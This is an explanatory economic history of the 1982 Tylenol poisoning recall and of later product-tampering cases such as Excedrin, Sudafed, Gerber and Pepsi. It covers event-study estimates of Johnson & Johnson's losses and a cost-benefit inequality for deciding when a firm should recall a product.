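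The capsules began to return to shops after about ten weeks, in a box with glued flaps. The bottle inside had a plastic band around its neck and a foil seal over its mouth, so a buyer could now see whether someone had opened the package. The capsules had not changed, and anyone who got past the seals could still pull them apart.

To get people to try the new packages, the company gave away 80 million coupons, each worth $2.50 off any Tylenol product. The 31 million recalled bottles sold for a little over $3 on average, so a coupon covered most of the price of a typical bottle. If customers had redeemed every coupon, the promotion would have cost $200 million, twice the $100 million cost of the recall. Most people throw coupons away, so the true cost was surely far lower, but it was still a large additional expense.

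Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to about 7%. By October 1983, a year after the recall, it had recovered to nearly 29%, more than 80% of its old share. (Retail Brew gives the starting share as 37%, which would make the recovery slightly smaller.) Joseph Riccardo of the investment bank Bear, Stearns called the recovery "a miracle, pure and simple". Barry wrote in 1986 that the brand had exceeded its former share "in short order". That cannot have happened in the first year, but it may have happened later. In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* put Tylenol's sales at $525 million a year, a little more than the company had once expected for 1983.

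Either the surveys had been too pessimistic, or the campaign had changed people's minds, or both. An unnamed Wall Street observer told TIME, less flatteringly, that Johnson & Johnson's managers had cast themselves as "self-sacrificing servants of the people" and convinced customers that they owed the company their help. On this view too, the recall helped the company by making its advertising believable.

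### Rivals and the new rules

Other makers of acetaminophen moved quickly. American Home Products put both of its Anacin-3 plants on three shifts a day. Bristol-Myers, which made Datril, would say only that demand was up considerably and that it was looking into new packaging. Burke told Moore that competitors did not seem to be exploiting the deaths unfairly. Nelson was less sure. Anacin-3's commercials compared it to Tylenol, and Nelson thought viewers would infer that nobody had died from Anacin-3.

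A year later TIME reported that Anacin-3, Panadol and Datril were all competing harder than before the poisonings. But competitors kept only about six of the 28 percentage points of market share that Tylenol lost. Those six points were still worth roughly $70 million a year in a $1.2 billion market. Rivals may have kept so little partly because their bottles were unsealed too, so a buyer who feared tampering had no good reason to feel safer with another brand.

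In early November 1982, a month after Schweiker had asked for a regulation, the FDA required makers of most nonprescription drugs to use packaging with a barrier or indicator that would show if someone had opened it. The label had to tell buyers what to look for. The requirement took effect in stages from February 1983 and exempted a few kinds of product, such as toothpaste and skin preparations.

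Johnson & Johnson had to redesign its package whatever the government did, since few people would have bought Tylenol in the old one. The rule soon made its competitors bear the same kind of expense, so none of them could undercut Tylenol by selling unsealed bottles. It also gave manufacturers one national standard, where they might have faced dozens of local ones like Cook County's.

Congress made product tampering a federal crime in the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, which President Reagan signed in October 1983. Anyone who tampered with a consumer product in reckless disregard of the danger to others could be sentenced to up to life in prison if someone died. The Act also covered threats and false reports of tampering. It did not require manufacturers to recall a poisoned product, and it did not give the FDA power to order a recall.

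### How an event study works

The largest cost may have been the damage to Tylenol's future, which the recall bill and the lost sales don't include. Economists have tried to measure it with event studies, which assume that a company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn in the future. If news changes those expectations, the price should move at once, and the size of the move is an estimate of what the news will cost the company over its lifetime.

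Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the news, so the researcher has to estimate what the price would have done without it:

1. Choose the day on which investors learned the news, and a window of trading days around it. For the poisonings the day is 30 September 1982.
2. Take a period of ordinary trading before the window and estimate how the share usually moves with the market. In the standard version, the share's expected return on a given day is *a* + *b* × the market's return on that day. The number *b* shows how strongly the share responds to the market.
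3. Use *a* and *b*, with the market's actual movements inside the window, to calculate the return that the share should have earned on each day.
4. Subtract this from the return that it did earn. The difference is the abnormal return. The sum of these differences over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Compare the sum with the share's normal day-to-day variation, to see whether chance could easily have produced it. Multiply it by the company's market value before the news to turn it into dollars.

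*Steps for Conducting an Event Study*, part of an online guide to data analysis, suggests using a t-test in the last step, or computer simulation when the returns are not normally distributed.

Johnson & Johnson's share price was $46⅛ before the news and fell by seven dollars, or 15%, within a few days. If the market had risen by 4% over those days and the share normally moved one for one with it, the abnormal return would be −19%, because investors would have lost 15% and also missed a 4% gain.

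This adjustment matters a great deal for the autumn of 1982 because American shares were at the start of a long boom and rose by about a tenth in October alone. Johnson & Johnson's price steadied in the low 40s, which was a continuing loss relative to the rising market, although it looks like a partial recovery without the adjustment. The estimated loss therefore depends heavily on how long a window the researcher chooses.

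### Two estimates of the loss

Mitchell's *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (1989) found that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market losses far exceeded the combined total of the direct costs of the poisonings and the losses it shared with other painkiller makers. Later writers give his estimate as $1.24 billion, though this figure appears mainly in secondhand accounts. Mitchell attributed the excess to lost brand-name capital.

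Mitchell was testing a theory that the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler had published in 1981. Buyers often cannot judge quality before they buy, so they pay extra for a name they trust. A firm that secretly lowers its quality saves money once, but loses those extra payments for good when customers find out. If a brand name earns its owner an extra $10 million a year, that income is worth $100 million today at an interest rate of 10%, so cheating is worthwhile only if it saves more than that. The theory predicts that a firm that disappoints its customers will lose far more than the cost of fixing the fault, and Mitchell's result fits that prediction.

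The fit is weaker than it looks, because Johnson & Johnson had not lowered its quality. Michael Maloney, an economist who worked with Mitchell on another study, says in his lecture notes, *Brand Names* (1999), that nobody knows whether consumers treated the tampering as a failure of quality by the company. He and Mitchell had found that an airline's share price falls after a crash that was the airline's fault and hardly moves after one that wasn't. Johnson & Johnson was not to blame for the tampering, but its shares still fell sharply.

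The two cases may have given customers different expectations about future risk. A crash caused by bad luck gives passengers no reason to expect another on the same airline, but the poisonings exposed a weakness in every unsealed bottle of Tylenol then on sale. Customers could excuse the company and still think its product more dangerous than they had believed. Young & Rubicam's polls found that combination of views.

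Maloney also says that the advertising needed to win back Tylenol's market share over the following year cost about as much as the stock-market loss. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of $1.24 billion. The company had expected Tylenol sales of about $500 million in 1983, and would hardly have spent two and a half times that on advertising. Even if all 80 million coupons had been redeemed, the promotion would have cost far less than $1.24 billion. Either Maloney was using a much smaller measure of the loss, or his summary is wrong.

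In the other main study, *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992), Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain estimated a larger loss, about 29% of the value of Johnson & Johnson's shares, or $2.31 billion. They focused mainly on the packaging rules and also examined 28 other drug companies. Those companies' shares did not fall around the time of the poisonings, but fell later, around the proceedings that led to the rules. The losses averaged $310 million per company and totaled about $8.68 billion.

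Most of the gap between $1.24 billion and $2.31 billion probably comes from the studies covering different lengths of time. If $2.31 billion was 29% of Johnson & Johnson's value, the company was worth about $8 billion. Mitchell's reported figure of $1.24 billion would then be about 16% of its value, close to the 15% fall in the share price in the first few days. The price never fell by close to 29%, so the larger estimate must include a longer period in which the market rose and Johnson & Johnson's shares lagged. That period probably included the packaging proceedings. If so, Dowdell and colleagues counted some of what investors expected the new rules to cost Johnson & Johnson, while Mitchell was trying to isolate the damage to the Tylenol name.

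A rough calculation suggests that the higher figure, $2.31 billion, covers more than Tylenol. The brand brought in 15 to 20% of the group's profits, and the same share of an $8 billion company is $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. The loss attributed to Mitchell is therefore about what investors would have lost if Tylenol had disappeared, and $2.31 billion is well above that. Tylenol was growing fast and may have been worth more than its current profits implied. Investors may also have feared for Johnson & Johnson's other products, now that nearly half of consumers knew who made Tylenol.

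The $8.68 billion loss at the other companies calls for more caution. It was about seven times what Americans spent on painkillers in a year, which seems far too much for the cost of plastic bands and foil seals, even on every nonprescription drug. Investors may have expected stricter regulation to follow. But the rules affected all 28 companies on the same dates, so any other bad news for drug companies in those weeks would also have affected the estimate. Including 28 companies does not average out such news, because they are in the same industry and it reaches all of them at once.

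Both estimates are forecasts that investors made in the autumn of 1982, when advertising experts were predicting the end of the brand. Investors had probably been too pessimistic, since Tylenol had most of its market back a year later, although regaining it was expensive. *Use of Event Studies to Estimate Brand Value* (2002), a Virginia Tech study, compared Mitchell's approach with other ways of valuing the loss, including the cost of building such a brand and the change in Tylenol's income. It concluded that these alternatives tend to be more accurate.

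Both estimates have problems, but by either one the cost of the recall was a small part of the loss. The recall cost $50 million after tax, which is about 4% of $1.24 billion and about 2% of $2.31 billion. The share price dropped by seven dollars, when the cost of the recall alone should have lowered it by only around 30 cents.

### What would have happened without a recall

Neither study can show whether the recall saved the company money. Investors learned of the deaths on 30 September and of the national recall on 5 October, and both estimates combine their reactions to the two. To isolate the effect of the recall, a researcher would need to know how Johnson & Johnson's shares would have performed if the company had left its capsules on sale.

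Looking only at the share price on 5 October would not isolate investors' reaction to the national recall. The company had already recalled two lots and cleared Tylenol from the Chicago area, so investors may have expected the wider recall and priced it in. News of the strychnine poisoning in California also came out at almost the same time, so a fall in the price that day could have reflected either dislike of the recall or fear of a second poisoner.

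Mitchell examined later incidents in which someone poisoned a painkiller and found significant stock-market losses in only one, the second Tylenol poisoning in 1986. His explanation is that Tylenol was the leading painkiller before both attacks, while the other brands had much less brand-name capital to lose. This is plausible, but a small brand inside a large drug company could lose most of its value without detectably moving the parent's share price. The comparison is also between strong and weak brands, so it does not show what happens to a strong brand whose owner refuses to recall the product.

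Share prices also do not measure the recall's benefit to the public. Barry noted that searches during the recall had found three more potentially lethal doses of cyanide in Extra-Strength bottles, all from the Chicago area, although the company's complaint mentioned only two. The city and the company had cleared the shops there before the national recall, so the national recall may not have taken any poisoned bottles off sale. It did remove millions of unsealed bottles that copycats could have poisoned.

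If Johnson & Johnson had kept its capsules on sale outside Chicago, as the FDA and the FBI advised on 4 October, the panic might have faded as tests kept coming back clean. But a copycat might also have killed someone with a bottle the company had chosen to leave on the shelf, and the 87% of users who did not blame the company would have had reason to reconsider. The recall did not need to be very likely to prevent this to pay for itself. If the loss from the poisonings was between $1.24 billion and $2.31 billion, a recall costing $50 million after tax was worthwhile for shareholders as long as it kept that loss from growing by another 2 to 4%.

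## 1986 to 1993: a second Tylenol poisoning and the choices of other firms

### A death in Yonkers

On 4 February 1986 Harriet Notarnicola bought a box of Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules at an A&P supermarket in Bronxville, a suburb of New York City, and took it home to nearby Yonkers. Diane Elsroth, a 23-year-old stenographer, was visiting Notarnicola's son Michael that week. Late on 7 February she had a headache, and Michael opened the box and brought her two capsules. She went to bed saying she did not feel well and was dead by the next day.

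The package had the three seals that Johnson & Johnson added after 1982. Michael testified that none of them looked disturbed, according to Judge Goettel's ruling in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a lawsuit that Elsroth's estate brought against McNeil and A&P.

A toxicologist smelled bitter almonds while testing samples from the autopsy, and on Monday 10 February the authorities announced that cyanide had killed Elsroth. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyanide-Laced Tylenol Kills Woman in N.Y* (1986) reports that A&P ordered Tylenol capsules out of more than 1,000 supermarkets in 24 states that day. The same day, Westchester County, which includes Yonkers and Bronxville, banned the sale of Extra-Strength capsules, and Governor Mario Cuomo advised everyone in New York State to stop taking Tylenol capsules. The FDA told people around Yonkers to avoid Tylenol but warned everyone else only about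 the lot that Elsroth's bottle came from. Tylenol's maker thought the incident was isolated.

Johnson & Johnson alerted the big retail chains and canceled its Tylenol advertising, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride*, and Walgreen and Osco drugstores cleared their shelves. By Tuesday morning the supermarket chains Ralphs, Vons and Safeway had done the same in Southern California. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Markets Pull Tylenol From Shelves After Death* (1986) reported that the head of the local grocers' association saw no reason to believe that any of the suspect lot was in the state.

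### The second bottle

On Thursday 13 February the FDA found five more poisoned capsules in a bottle from a Woolworth's store two blocks from the A&P. This bottle came from a plant in Puerto Rico and Elsroth's from Fort Washington, but the cyanide in both was chemically identical. Burke reasoned, as the company had in 1982, that poisoned bottles from two plants were unlikely to turn up so close together unless someone had poisoned them locally. But the Los Angeles Times' *Agencies Pursue Massive Probe of Tylenol Poisoning* reported him as also saying that the second bottle seemed to have its original factory seal "at all three points" and that he could not yet rule out poisoning at a plant.

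Intact seals were bad news for the company even if its plants were safe, because if someone in Bronxville had opened and reclosed the packages without leaving a trace, the protection introduced after 1982 had failed. The FBI settled the point two weeks later, when it announced that laboratory work had found signs of tampering on both bottles that earlier tests had missed (Stars and Stripes, the newspaper of the American armed forces, 1986). McNeil already knew this could happen. One of its officials called people capable of it "the Rembrandt kind of criminals", and according to Goettel, the company's own research had shown that a determined tamperer with sophisticated methods could get past the seals and leave nothing that an average buyer would notice.

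After the second bottle turned up, the FDA told people nationwide to avoid Tylenol capsules of every lot and strength. Johnson & Johnson recalled capsules from Westchester County and asked shops elsewhere to take them off sale. Burke insisted at a press conference on Friday that this was not a national recall. Distribution had stopped, he said, so asking everyone to send the bottles back would accomplish nothing. According to the Pink Sheet, another reason he gave was that the company did not know how to improve its packaging. The 1982 recall had allowed the company to introduce a safer package, but this time it had none to offer. Burke still hoped to keep selling capsules, and said the company would "make that decision with the consumer".

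He gave up that hope within three days. On Monday 17 February Burke announced that Johnson & Johnson would stop making all nonprescription capsules and would replace those already in shops and homes. The decision covered sinus remedies and a menstrual painkiller as well as Tylenol, although nobody had poisoned those. The Press' *Pain-killer sales stopped* (1986) reported that it applied in the United States and 14 other countries. No third poisoned bottle had turned up around Bronxville over the weekend. Burke said that consumer research and a review of the available technology had found no better way to protect customers, according to a second Stars and Stripes (1986) report. On Friday he had used the lack of a better package to argue against a recall.

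### Caplets and the cost of giving up capsules

Capsules then made up about a third of Tylenol's sales of $525 million a year, though TIME's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* put the share at 30%. Johnson & Johnson was therefore giving up roughly $160 million to $175 million in annual sales, but it had a good chance of keeping most of the customers because it had been selling caplets since 1983. It had designed them for people who found capsules easier to swallow, and by 1986 they made up about 15% of Tylenol sales.

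McNeil hurried to fill the empty shelves with caplets and tablets before retailers gave the space to other brands. It put two of its three plants on triple shifts, which the third was already running. Retailers who returned capsules received credit toward tablets and caplets, and consumers received coupons, according to Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time to Provide*, a trade report. In a company survey of 400 painkiller users, 87% thought such a poisoning could happen with any brand of capsule. If they were right, customers who were afraid of capsules had no need to change brands, because they could buy Tylenol as caplets or tablets.

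Elsroth's mother called the withdrawal of capsules "three years too late". The company had known since 1982 that capsules were its weak point, and the FDA's packaging rule of that November described tablets as harder to tamper with. Burke said that after the Chicago deaths the company had chosen to put three seals on each bottle, wait for a way to seal the capsules themselves, and encourage a gradual move to caplets. Other firms found ways to seal capsules. Eli Lilly wrapped a thin belt of gelatin around the join, and Sterling Drug welded the halves of its Panadol capsules with sound waves. Johnson & Johnson told TIME that it had studied such methods and decided that none was completely secure.

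O'Dwyer's gives a commercial explanation. It argues that Burke knew tablets were safe, but also knew that Tylenol would be at a disadvantage if it sold only tablets while competitors kept their capsules. The two explanations are compatible. In 1982 capsules sold at a premium of more than 20%, and the company had no caplets to offer people who preferred capsules, so giving capsules up would have cost it far more then than in 1986.

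Elsroth's estate argued that selling capsules at all was a design defect, since the company had a safer form available. Goettel rejected this and the estate's other claims, including one for $92 million in punitive damages. He held that drug makers had no duty to design products that would frustrate criminals. He added that anyone skilled enough to get past the seals could have poisoned tablets just as well. This last argument is weak. The company was telling customers that a caplet could not be poisoned in this way because most poisons would break it down.

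That April, the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss* reported that the withdrawal cost $85 million after tax. The 1982 recall had cost $50 million after tax. But customers came back much faster than in 1982. David Clare, the company's president, told shareholders that Tylenol sales had nearly recovered within about two months of the poisoning. He thought this might be partly because the company got its coupons out in four or five weeks, half the time it had needed in 1982.

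### How voluntary the decision was

Government orders, the threat of them, lost customers and retailers clearing their shelves can all push a firm into a halt that looks voluntary, and most of these pressures were greater in 1986 than in 1982. The known bans in 1982 covered a small part of the country. By Friday 14 February 1986, ten states had banned Extra-Strength capsules, and New York City sent police officers into shops to make sure the capsules were gone. By Monday, 14 states had banned them and Italy had banned Tylenol as well, according to another report in Stars and Stripes (1986). Several national chains had also cleared their shelves before the company asked them to.

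The sales halt of 13 February therefore deserves little credit as a voluntary act. The FDA was telling people not to take the capsules, and many large shops had stopped selling them. It is unclear how many state bans came before the company's request, but Johnson & Johnson could have kept few of the sales it gave up.

The state bans did not require Johnson & Johnson to give up capsules permanently. They applied to Tylenol capsules, and the states could have lifted them once the scare was over. Andrew O'Rourke, the elected head of Westchester County, suggested that the federal government control the sale of all nonprescription drugs in capsules, but the FDA called the idea premature and Burke also disagreed with it. The next day Burke gave up capsules anyway. Most other drug companies said they would keep theirs. Oleh Denysyk, a drug analyst, said in the Christian Science Monitor's *Jitters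 in drug industry over new Tylenol case may be short lived* that "not everyone can afford to abandon a $70 to $100 million product line". Johnson & Johnson abandoned a larger one with no promise from its rivals that they would do the same.

Johnson & Johnson still had strong business reasons to stop selling capsules. Burke said that the Chicago poisonings had cost the company $250 million and that it would now "have to start all over again". If it spent similar sums to restore confidence in capsules, a third poisoner, perhaps copying the second, could undo the work. Its surveys that week found that a sizable number of capsule users did not know if they would ever take capsules again. Goettel wrote in a footnote that McNeil had stopped selling capsules "in an effort to bolster consumer confidence".

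The company may also have feared lawsuits. In the insurance case that Barry decided later that year, Johnson & Johnson conceded that leaving Tylenol on sale in 1982 would have been negligent if anyone else had died. Drug makers had less to fear from tampering suits after Goettel's ruling, at least in New York, but the company could not have counted on that in February 1986.

Burke said the company could not control tampering once capsules had left its plants, and so owed it to consumers to remove them. The events fit this explanation and the commercial one equally well, because with caplets ready, the safer course was probably also the more profitable. Investors seem to have approved. TIME reported that the share price fell by more than five dollars in the week after the poisoning and rose by $1.50 in the week of the announcement, though neither figure is adjusted for movements in the wider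 market.

### Excedrin and Contac

Some pharmacists predicted that the decision would force other companies to stop selling capsules. One in Chicago said it would "knock everyone out of the box", according to a United Press International story in the University Daily Kansan (1986). Bristol-Myers, which made Excedrin and Datril, kept selling its capsules for four more months.

Sue Snow, a 40-year-old bank manager in Auburn, Washington, died on 11 June 1986 after taking Extra-Strength Excedrin. The following Tuesday, after investigators found cyanide in her blood and her bottle, Bristol-Myers asked shops nationwide to "quarantine" Excedrin capsules by taking them off the shelves without sending them back. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, saw "no evidence that this is anything but a local, isolated event", the Los Angeles Times' *Stores Asked to Remove Pills After Poisoning* reported. A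 second poisoned bottle turned up on Wednesday, and the company began a national recall. On Friday it announced that it would give up nonprescription capsules.

Giving up capsules was easy for Bristol-Myers. More than 90% of the customers for Excedrin, Datril and two of its other brands already took tablets, and the company expected to have caplets ready within weeks, according to Citeline's *Bristol-Myers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business With Plans to Introduce New Caplet Dosages*. Capsules were a much smaller part of its business than they had been of Johnson & Johnson's, and its largest rival had already stopped selling them. Bristol-Myers also kept the option of returning to capsules if sealing technology improved.

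Young was right that the poisoning was local. Stella Nickell's husband, Bruce, had also died after taking poisoned Excedrin, and a jury later convicted her of crimes connected to both deaths, according to a history of the tampering cases posted on RallyPoint, a social network for the military. The national recall therefore probably removed no poison from shops outside Washington State, but the company could not have known that at the time.

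The drug company SmithKline Beckman went back to capsules. On 21 March 1986 it had withdrawn the cold remedy Contac and two other products nationwide after someone tampered with capsules, allegedly to profit from a fall in the company's share price. Contac returned in June as a caplet and as a capsule with two gelatin bands. Retailers ordered about $20 million worth in the first days, and about 60% of the orders were for capsules. SmithKline got the FDA approval it needed for the caplet quickly only because another manufacturer let it rely on an existing approval for the same formula. A firm that wants to switch to a safer form may need months to get one onto the market. SmithKline dropped Dietac, a diet capsule affected by the same tampering. Dietac's sales had already been declining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contac Coming Back in Caplets--and Capsules*.

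### Encaprin, which nobody poisoned

In late March 1986 an anonymous caller told Procter & Gamble that he had put cyanide in Encaprin, its aspirin capsule. He gave a lot number that did not exist and said he had placed the capsules in Walgreen stores around Detroit, where Walgreen had no stores. The chain still removed Encaprin from all 1,170 of its stores. The Los Angeles Times article *Walgreen Pulls Encaprin After Tampering Warning* quoted a Walgreen official as saying, "It doesn't take much to get the wheels started these days."

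Procter & Gamble recalled Encaprin, found no tampering and put it back on sale in early April, but withdrew it for good that summer. The brand had struggled against ibuprofen and Tylenol even before the hoax, which RallyPoint's history blames for a steep fall in sales. It had gone on sale nationally in May 1984, the same month the FDA allowed ibuprofen to be sold without a prescription. The company also had no obvious substitute for the capsule, which was sold on the strength of its many small coated grains of aspirin, meant to be gentle on the stomach. A tablet of the same drug would have been much like the aspirin that other companies already sold.

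The company had good evidence that the threat was false before it recalled anything. But to keep Encaprin on sale, it would have had to persuade Walgreen and other chains to restock it a few weeks after Elsroth's death. The chains had little to lose by refusing, because Encaprin was a minor brand of aspirin.

### Sudafed

Burroughs Wellcome had better packaging than Johnson & Johnson when a poisoner chose its Sudafed 12-Hour decongestant in 1991. A band sealed each capsule, and the capsules came in a foil-backed plastic sheet inside a sealed box. The sheet and the box were supposed to carry matching code numbers. The poisoner replaced some capsules with poisoned imitations and put the sheets into other boxes. The CDC's *Cyanide Poisonings Associated with Over-the-Counter Medication* (1991) reports that the numbers did not match on any of the four poisoned packages investigators had found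 by early March. The poisoner had also damaged the physical seals on three of the packages, which a careful customer might have noticed, but only the codes showed the tampering on the fourth.

Three people in western Washington collapsed on 2, 9 and 17 February after taking the capsules, and two of them died. The first victim survived because paramedics and doctors treated her quickly, and her doctor noticed the mismatched codes. Police and federal investigators began work on her case on 15 February but did not tell the public for another two weeks. The third victim bought his box on 17 February, so a warning on the day the investigation began might have saved him. At that point, however, the investigators knew of only one victim, and someone might have targeted her specifically.

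On Friday 1 March the authorities learned that the woman who fell ill on 9 February had also taken cyanide with her Sudafed. Burroughs Wellcome recalled the capsules nationwide that weekend, about a million packages in all. The CDC dates the recall to Saturday, while the Roanoke Times' *Poisonings Prompt Recall of Medicine* (1991) dates it to Sunday. The company's president, Phil Tracy, said it was acting "despite what appears to be a localized situation".

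Unlike most national recalls of the period, this one probably removed poisoned capsules. The FBI found cyanide in a capsule from a K mart near Tacoma, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cyanide Found in Recalled Sudafed Pill, FBI Confirms*. But clearing the shops does not help someone who already has the product at home and misses the news. A fourth person took a poisoned capsule in March, after the recall and while it was being widely reported, and died. *Poisonings Associated With Cyanide in Over the Counter Cold Medication* (Logan, Howard and Kiesel, 1993) describes that case and the first three.

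Burroughs Wellcome recalled the capsules before it had a tablet to replace them. It later announced one and said 85% of its Sudafed customers would buy it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maker to Market Sudafed in Tablets*. It also recovered part of its loss. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991), a judge allowed it in June to sell, donate or otherwise dispose of more than 28 million capsules that had never left its possession, and the company said it would distribute them abroad. The FDA had checked the plant and accepted that the tampering took place elsewhere.

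### Gerber and Pepsi refuse

Gerber faced reports of broken glass in its baby food in February 1986, the same week Johnson & Johnson gave up capsules. By 20 February, parents in at least eight states had reported fragments, and tests had confirmed glass in two jars from Georgia. Gerber and the FDA called the cases isolated among the more than a billion jars the company produced each year, according to the Associated Press' *More Glass Reported Found in Gerber Baby Food* (1986). The FDA suspected that jars had chipped in shipping.

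Some supermarkets removed Gerber products, and on 23 February Governor Harry Hughes of Maryland banned the sale of its strained peaches. Gerber kept selling its food elsewhere and sued Maryland the next day for $150 million, accusing officials of creating "a climate of fear and confusion". The Los Angeles Times' *Baby Food Ban Stirs Suit* (1986) noted that people in 13 states had reported glass by then, but only Maryland had imposed a ban. Hughes lifted the ban on 14 March, after federal tests indicated that a manufacturing defect had not caused the glass, and Gerber dropped the suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

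The tests supported Gerber's refusal, but they did not prove the reports false. Some jars did contain glass, and a fragment can hurt a baby whether the jar broke in the factory or in a truck. The better argument for refusing was that Gerber had no safer container ready, so a recall would have replaced many millions of undamaged jars with new ones that could chip in the same way.

In June 1993 two customers in the Seattle area reported finding syringes in cans of Diet Pepsi. The FDA (1993) advised people in the region to pour the drink into a glass before drinking it, and said nobody had been hurt. Within days the agency was investigating at least a dozen complaints from nine states. Pepsi refused to recall any product. Its spokesman, Andrew Giangola, said the company had not confirmed any report involving an unopened container and that the FDA agreed a recall was unnecessary, according to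 the Los Angeles Times' *Pepsi Plans No Recall of Drinks as Reports of Syringes Spread*.

The manufacturing evidence supported Pepsi. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that some of the cans in the complaints had been made six months apart, and that inspectors found no syringe in any can they opened themselves. Someone tampering at the factories would have had to put syringes into cans over many months, at widely separated plants, without anyone finding one until the same week in June. False reports following the first news stories were a much simpler explanation.

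The FDA soon announced that someone had been arrested for making a false report. A security camera in a Colorado supermarket then recorded a shopper who appeared to be pushing a syringe into a can, and Pepsi sent the tape to television stations. Holmes (1993) reported in a public relations trade publication that no large supermarket chain removed the drink and that early research found little or no effect on sales. A later Mental Floss article put Pepsi's loss at $25 million in a few days. Lost sales of that size could still have looked small to a company as large as Pepsi.

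### What separated the firms that stopped

Citeline's report on Excedrin describes a "second-bottle rule", under which a company can do little except recall everything once tampering turns up in a second bottle. The rule makes sense because a single poisoned bottle may be part of a private murder and pose no danger to other customers, while a second one in a shop or a stranger's home means that anyone could be the next victim. Johnson & Johnson halted sales nationally on the day the second bottle turned up, Bristol-Myers moved from a quarantine to a recall, and Burroughs Wellcome acted within two days of learning about a second victim. Gerber did not follow the rule after glass turned up in two jars, but glass can get into a jar by accident, unlike cyanide into a capsule.

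The FDA's opinion mattered less than this evidence. Young called the Excedrin case local, but the company recalled its capsules nationwide. Tracy recalled Sudafed nationwide even though he himself described the danger as local. The agency supported Gerber and Pepsi when they refused to recall their products, which must have helped them with the public. But once people had died, the drug companies did not treat similar reassurance as a reason to keep selling.

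Retailers probably mattered more. Walgreen removed Tylenol and Encaprin from its shelves, and Anacin-3 after a man in Texas died, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stores Pull Anacin 3 After Cyanide Death* reported. When stores remove a product, customers can't find it even if the manufacturer refuses a recall. Pepsi's large retailers kept selling it, and a supermarket had far more to lose by going without Pepsi in June than without one brand of aspirin.

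Having a substitute ready seems to have affected how long a halt lasted more than whether it happened. Burroughs Wellcome recalled Sudafed without a replacement on the shelf, and Johnson & Johnson recalled its capsules in 1982 before caplets existed. But Johnson & Johnson was selling capsules again in about ten weeks. The firms that gave up capsules for good in 1986 had caplets on sale or almost ready, or had few capsule customers to lose. SmithKline, whose customers still preferred capsules, went back to selling them. Mitchell found that among the later painkiller poisonings, only the 1986 Tylenol attack caused a significant loss in share price, which suggests that the other companies had less at stake.

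These cases are few, and the causes are hard to separate. Pepsi had the weakest evidence of danger, no other form in which to sell its drink, and the prospect of an enormous recall across more than 400 bottling plants. Any of these could explain why it refused. A firm with several confirmed deaths, a product it could not replace and retailers willing to keep selling it would be a more telling case, but none of these firms met all three conditions.

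Pepsi was right to refuse a recall, which would have destroyed good cans and encouraged more false reports. The FBI had similarly feared in 1982 that a recall might encourage the poisoner. Procter & Gamble did recall its product over a hoax, which protected nobody. Pepsi's customers could also protect themselves simply by pouring the drink into a glass, so the company could keep selling while the FDA investigated. Tylenol's customers had no similar way to protect themselves in 1986, because the poisoned bottles looked the same as the safe ones.

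## 1985 to 2026: research on when firms recall and whether it pays

### The decision as an inequality

A company that cares only about profit should recall a product when the recall would cost less than the losses it can expect from leaving the product on sale. As an inequality, the condition is

*C* < *p* × *V*

*C* is the cost of the recall, *p* is the chance that keeping the product on sale leads to further harm, and *V* is the brand value the company would then lose plus the liability it would incur. A recall pays if *p* is at least *C*/*V*.

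The 1982 Tylenol recall cost $50 million after tax, and the lower of the two published estimates of Johnson & Johnson's stock-market loss is $1.24 billion. On financial grounds alone, the company should have recalled its capsules if it saw more than about a 4% chance (50 ÷ 1,240) that leaving them on sale would lead to another death and a second loss of that size.

The $1.24 billion used for *V* is only a stand-in, because it measures what investors thought the company had already lost, whereas *V* should be what it still had to lose. That loss was roughly the whole value of the Tylenol brand, so if investors were right, little remained to protect and the recall was hard to justify on commercial grounds. But Burke expected to save the name. If he thought the rescued brand would be worth $600 million, his threshold was about 8%. A company therefore has more reason to pay for a recall if it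 expects its brand to recover.

*p* should include only the risk that a recall would remove, because some buyers never hear of the recall and go on using what they have at home. If keeping the product on sale carries a 10% chance of another death and a recall would still leave a 3% chance, the company should use 7%.

The liability in *V* is harder to estimate than the brand value. In *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, Garber and Adams (1998) separate the direct costs of liability, such as legal fees, settlements and judgments, from indirect ones, such as sales lost because of a lawsuit. They point out that one verdict can change the terms on which a carmaker settles dozens of similar cases, and that a company usually cannot control these costs once they start to rise. The worst outcomes are therefore far more expensive than the typical one, and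 a manager who plans around the typical one will recall too rarely.

### What moves the threshold

The inequality leaves out harm that the company never pays for. Suppose another poisoning in 1982 would have done $500 million of damage to victims, their families and other people who could not recover it from Johnson & Johnson. A recall would then have been worthwhile for the public at any risk above 2.9%, but for the company only above 4%. At a risk of 3.5%, a company that considered only its own losses would have refused a recall that was in the public's interest. The gap is wider when the people in danger aren't customers, such as pedestrians who could be killed by a car with bad brakes, because they can't respond by buying less from the company.

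Doubt about the cause also makes a recall less attractive. If there is only an even chance that anyone will trace the next injury to the product, the company expects to lose half as much and its threshold doubles to 8%. Cyanide leaves little doubt, since a laboratory can find it in the body and in the bottle. A drug that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks could stay on sale for years before anyone made the connection.

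It might seem obvious that a company expecting an order from a regulator would recall sooner, but the arithmetic is less simple. Let *g* be the chance that an order arrives before anyone else is hurt. A company that waits then expects to lose *g* × *C* + (1 − *g*) × *p* × *V*. If an ordered recall costs the same as a voluntary one, *g* cancels out when the company compares this sum with *C*, and the threshold stays where it was. The expected order matters only if being forced costs extra, perhaps because customers think less of a company that had to be made to act. Calling that extra cost *F*, the condition becomes

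*C* < *p* × *V* + *g* × *F* ÷ (1 − *g*)

If *g*, the chance of an order, were 50% and *F* were $20 million, the Tylenol threshold would fall from 4% to 2.4%. In October 1982, *g* was close to zero because the FDA had no power to order a drug recall.

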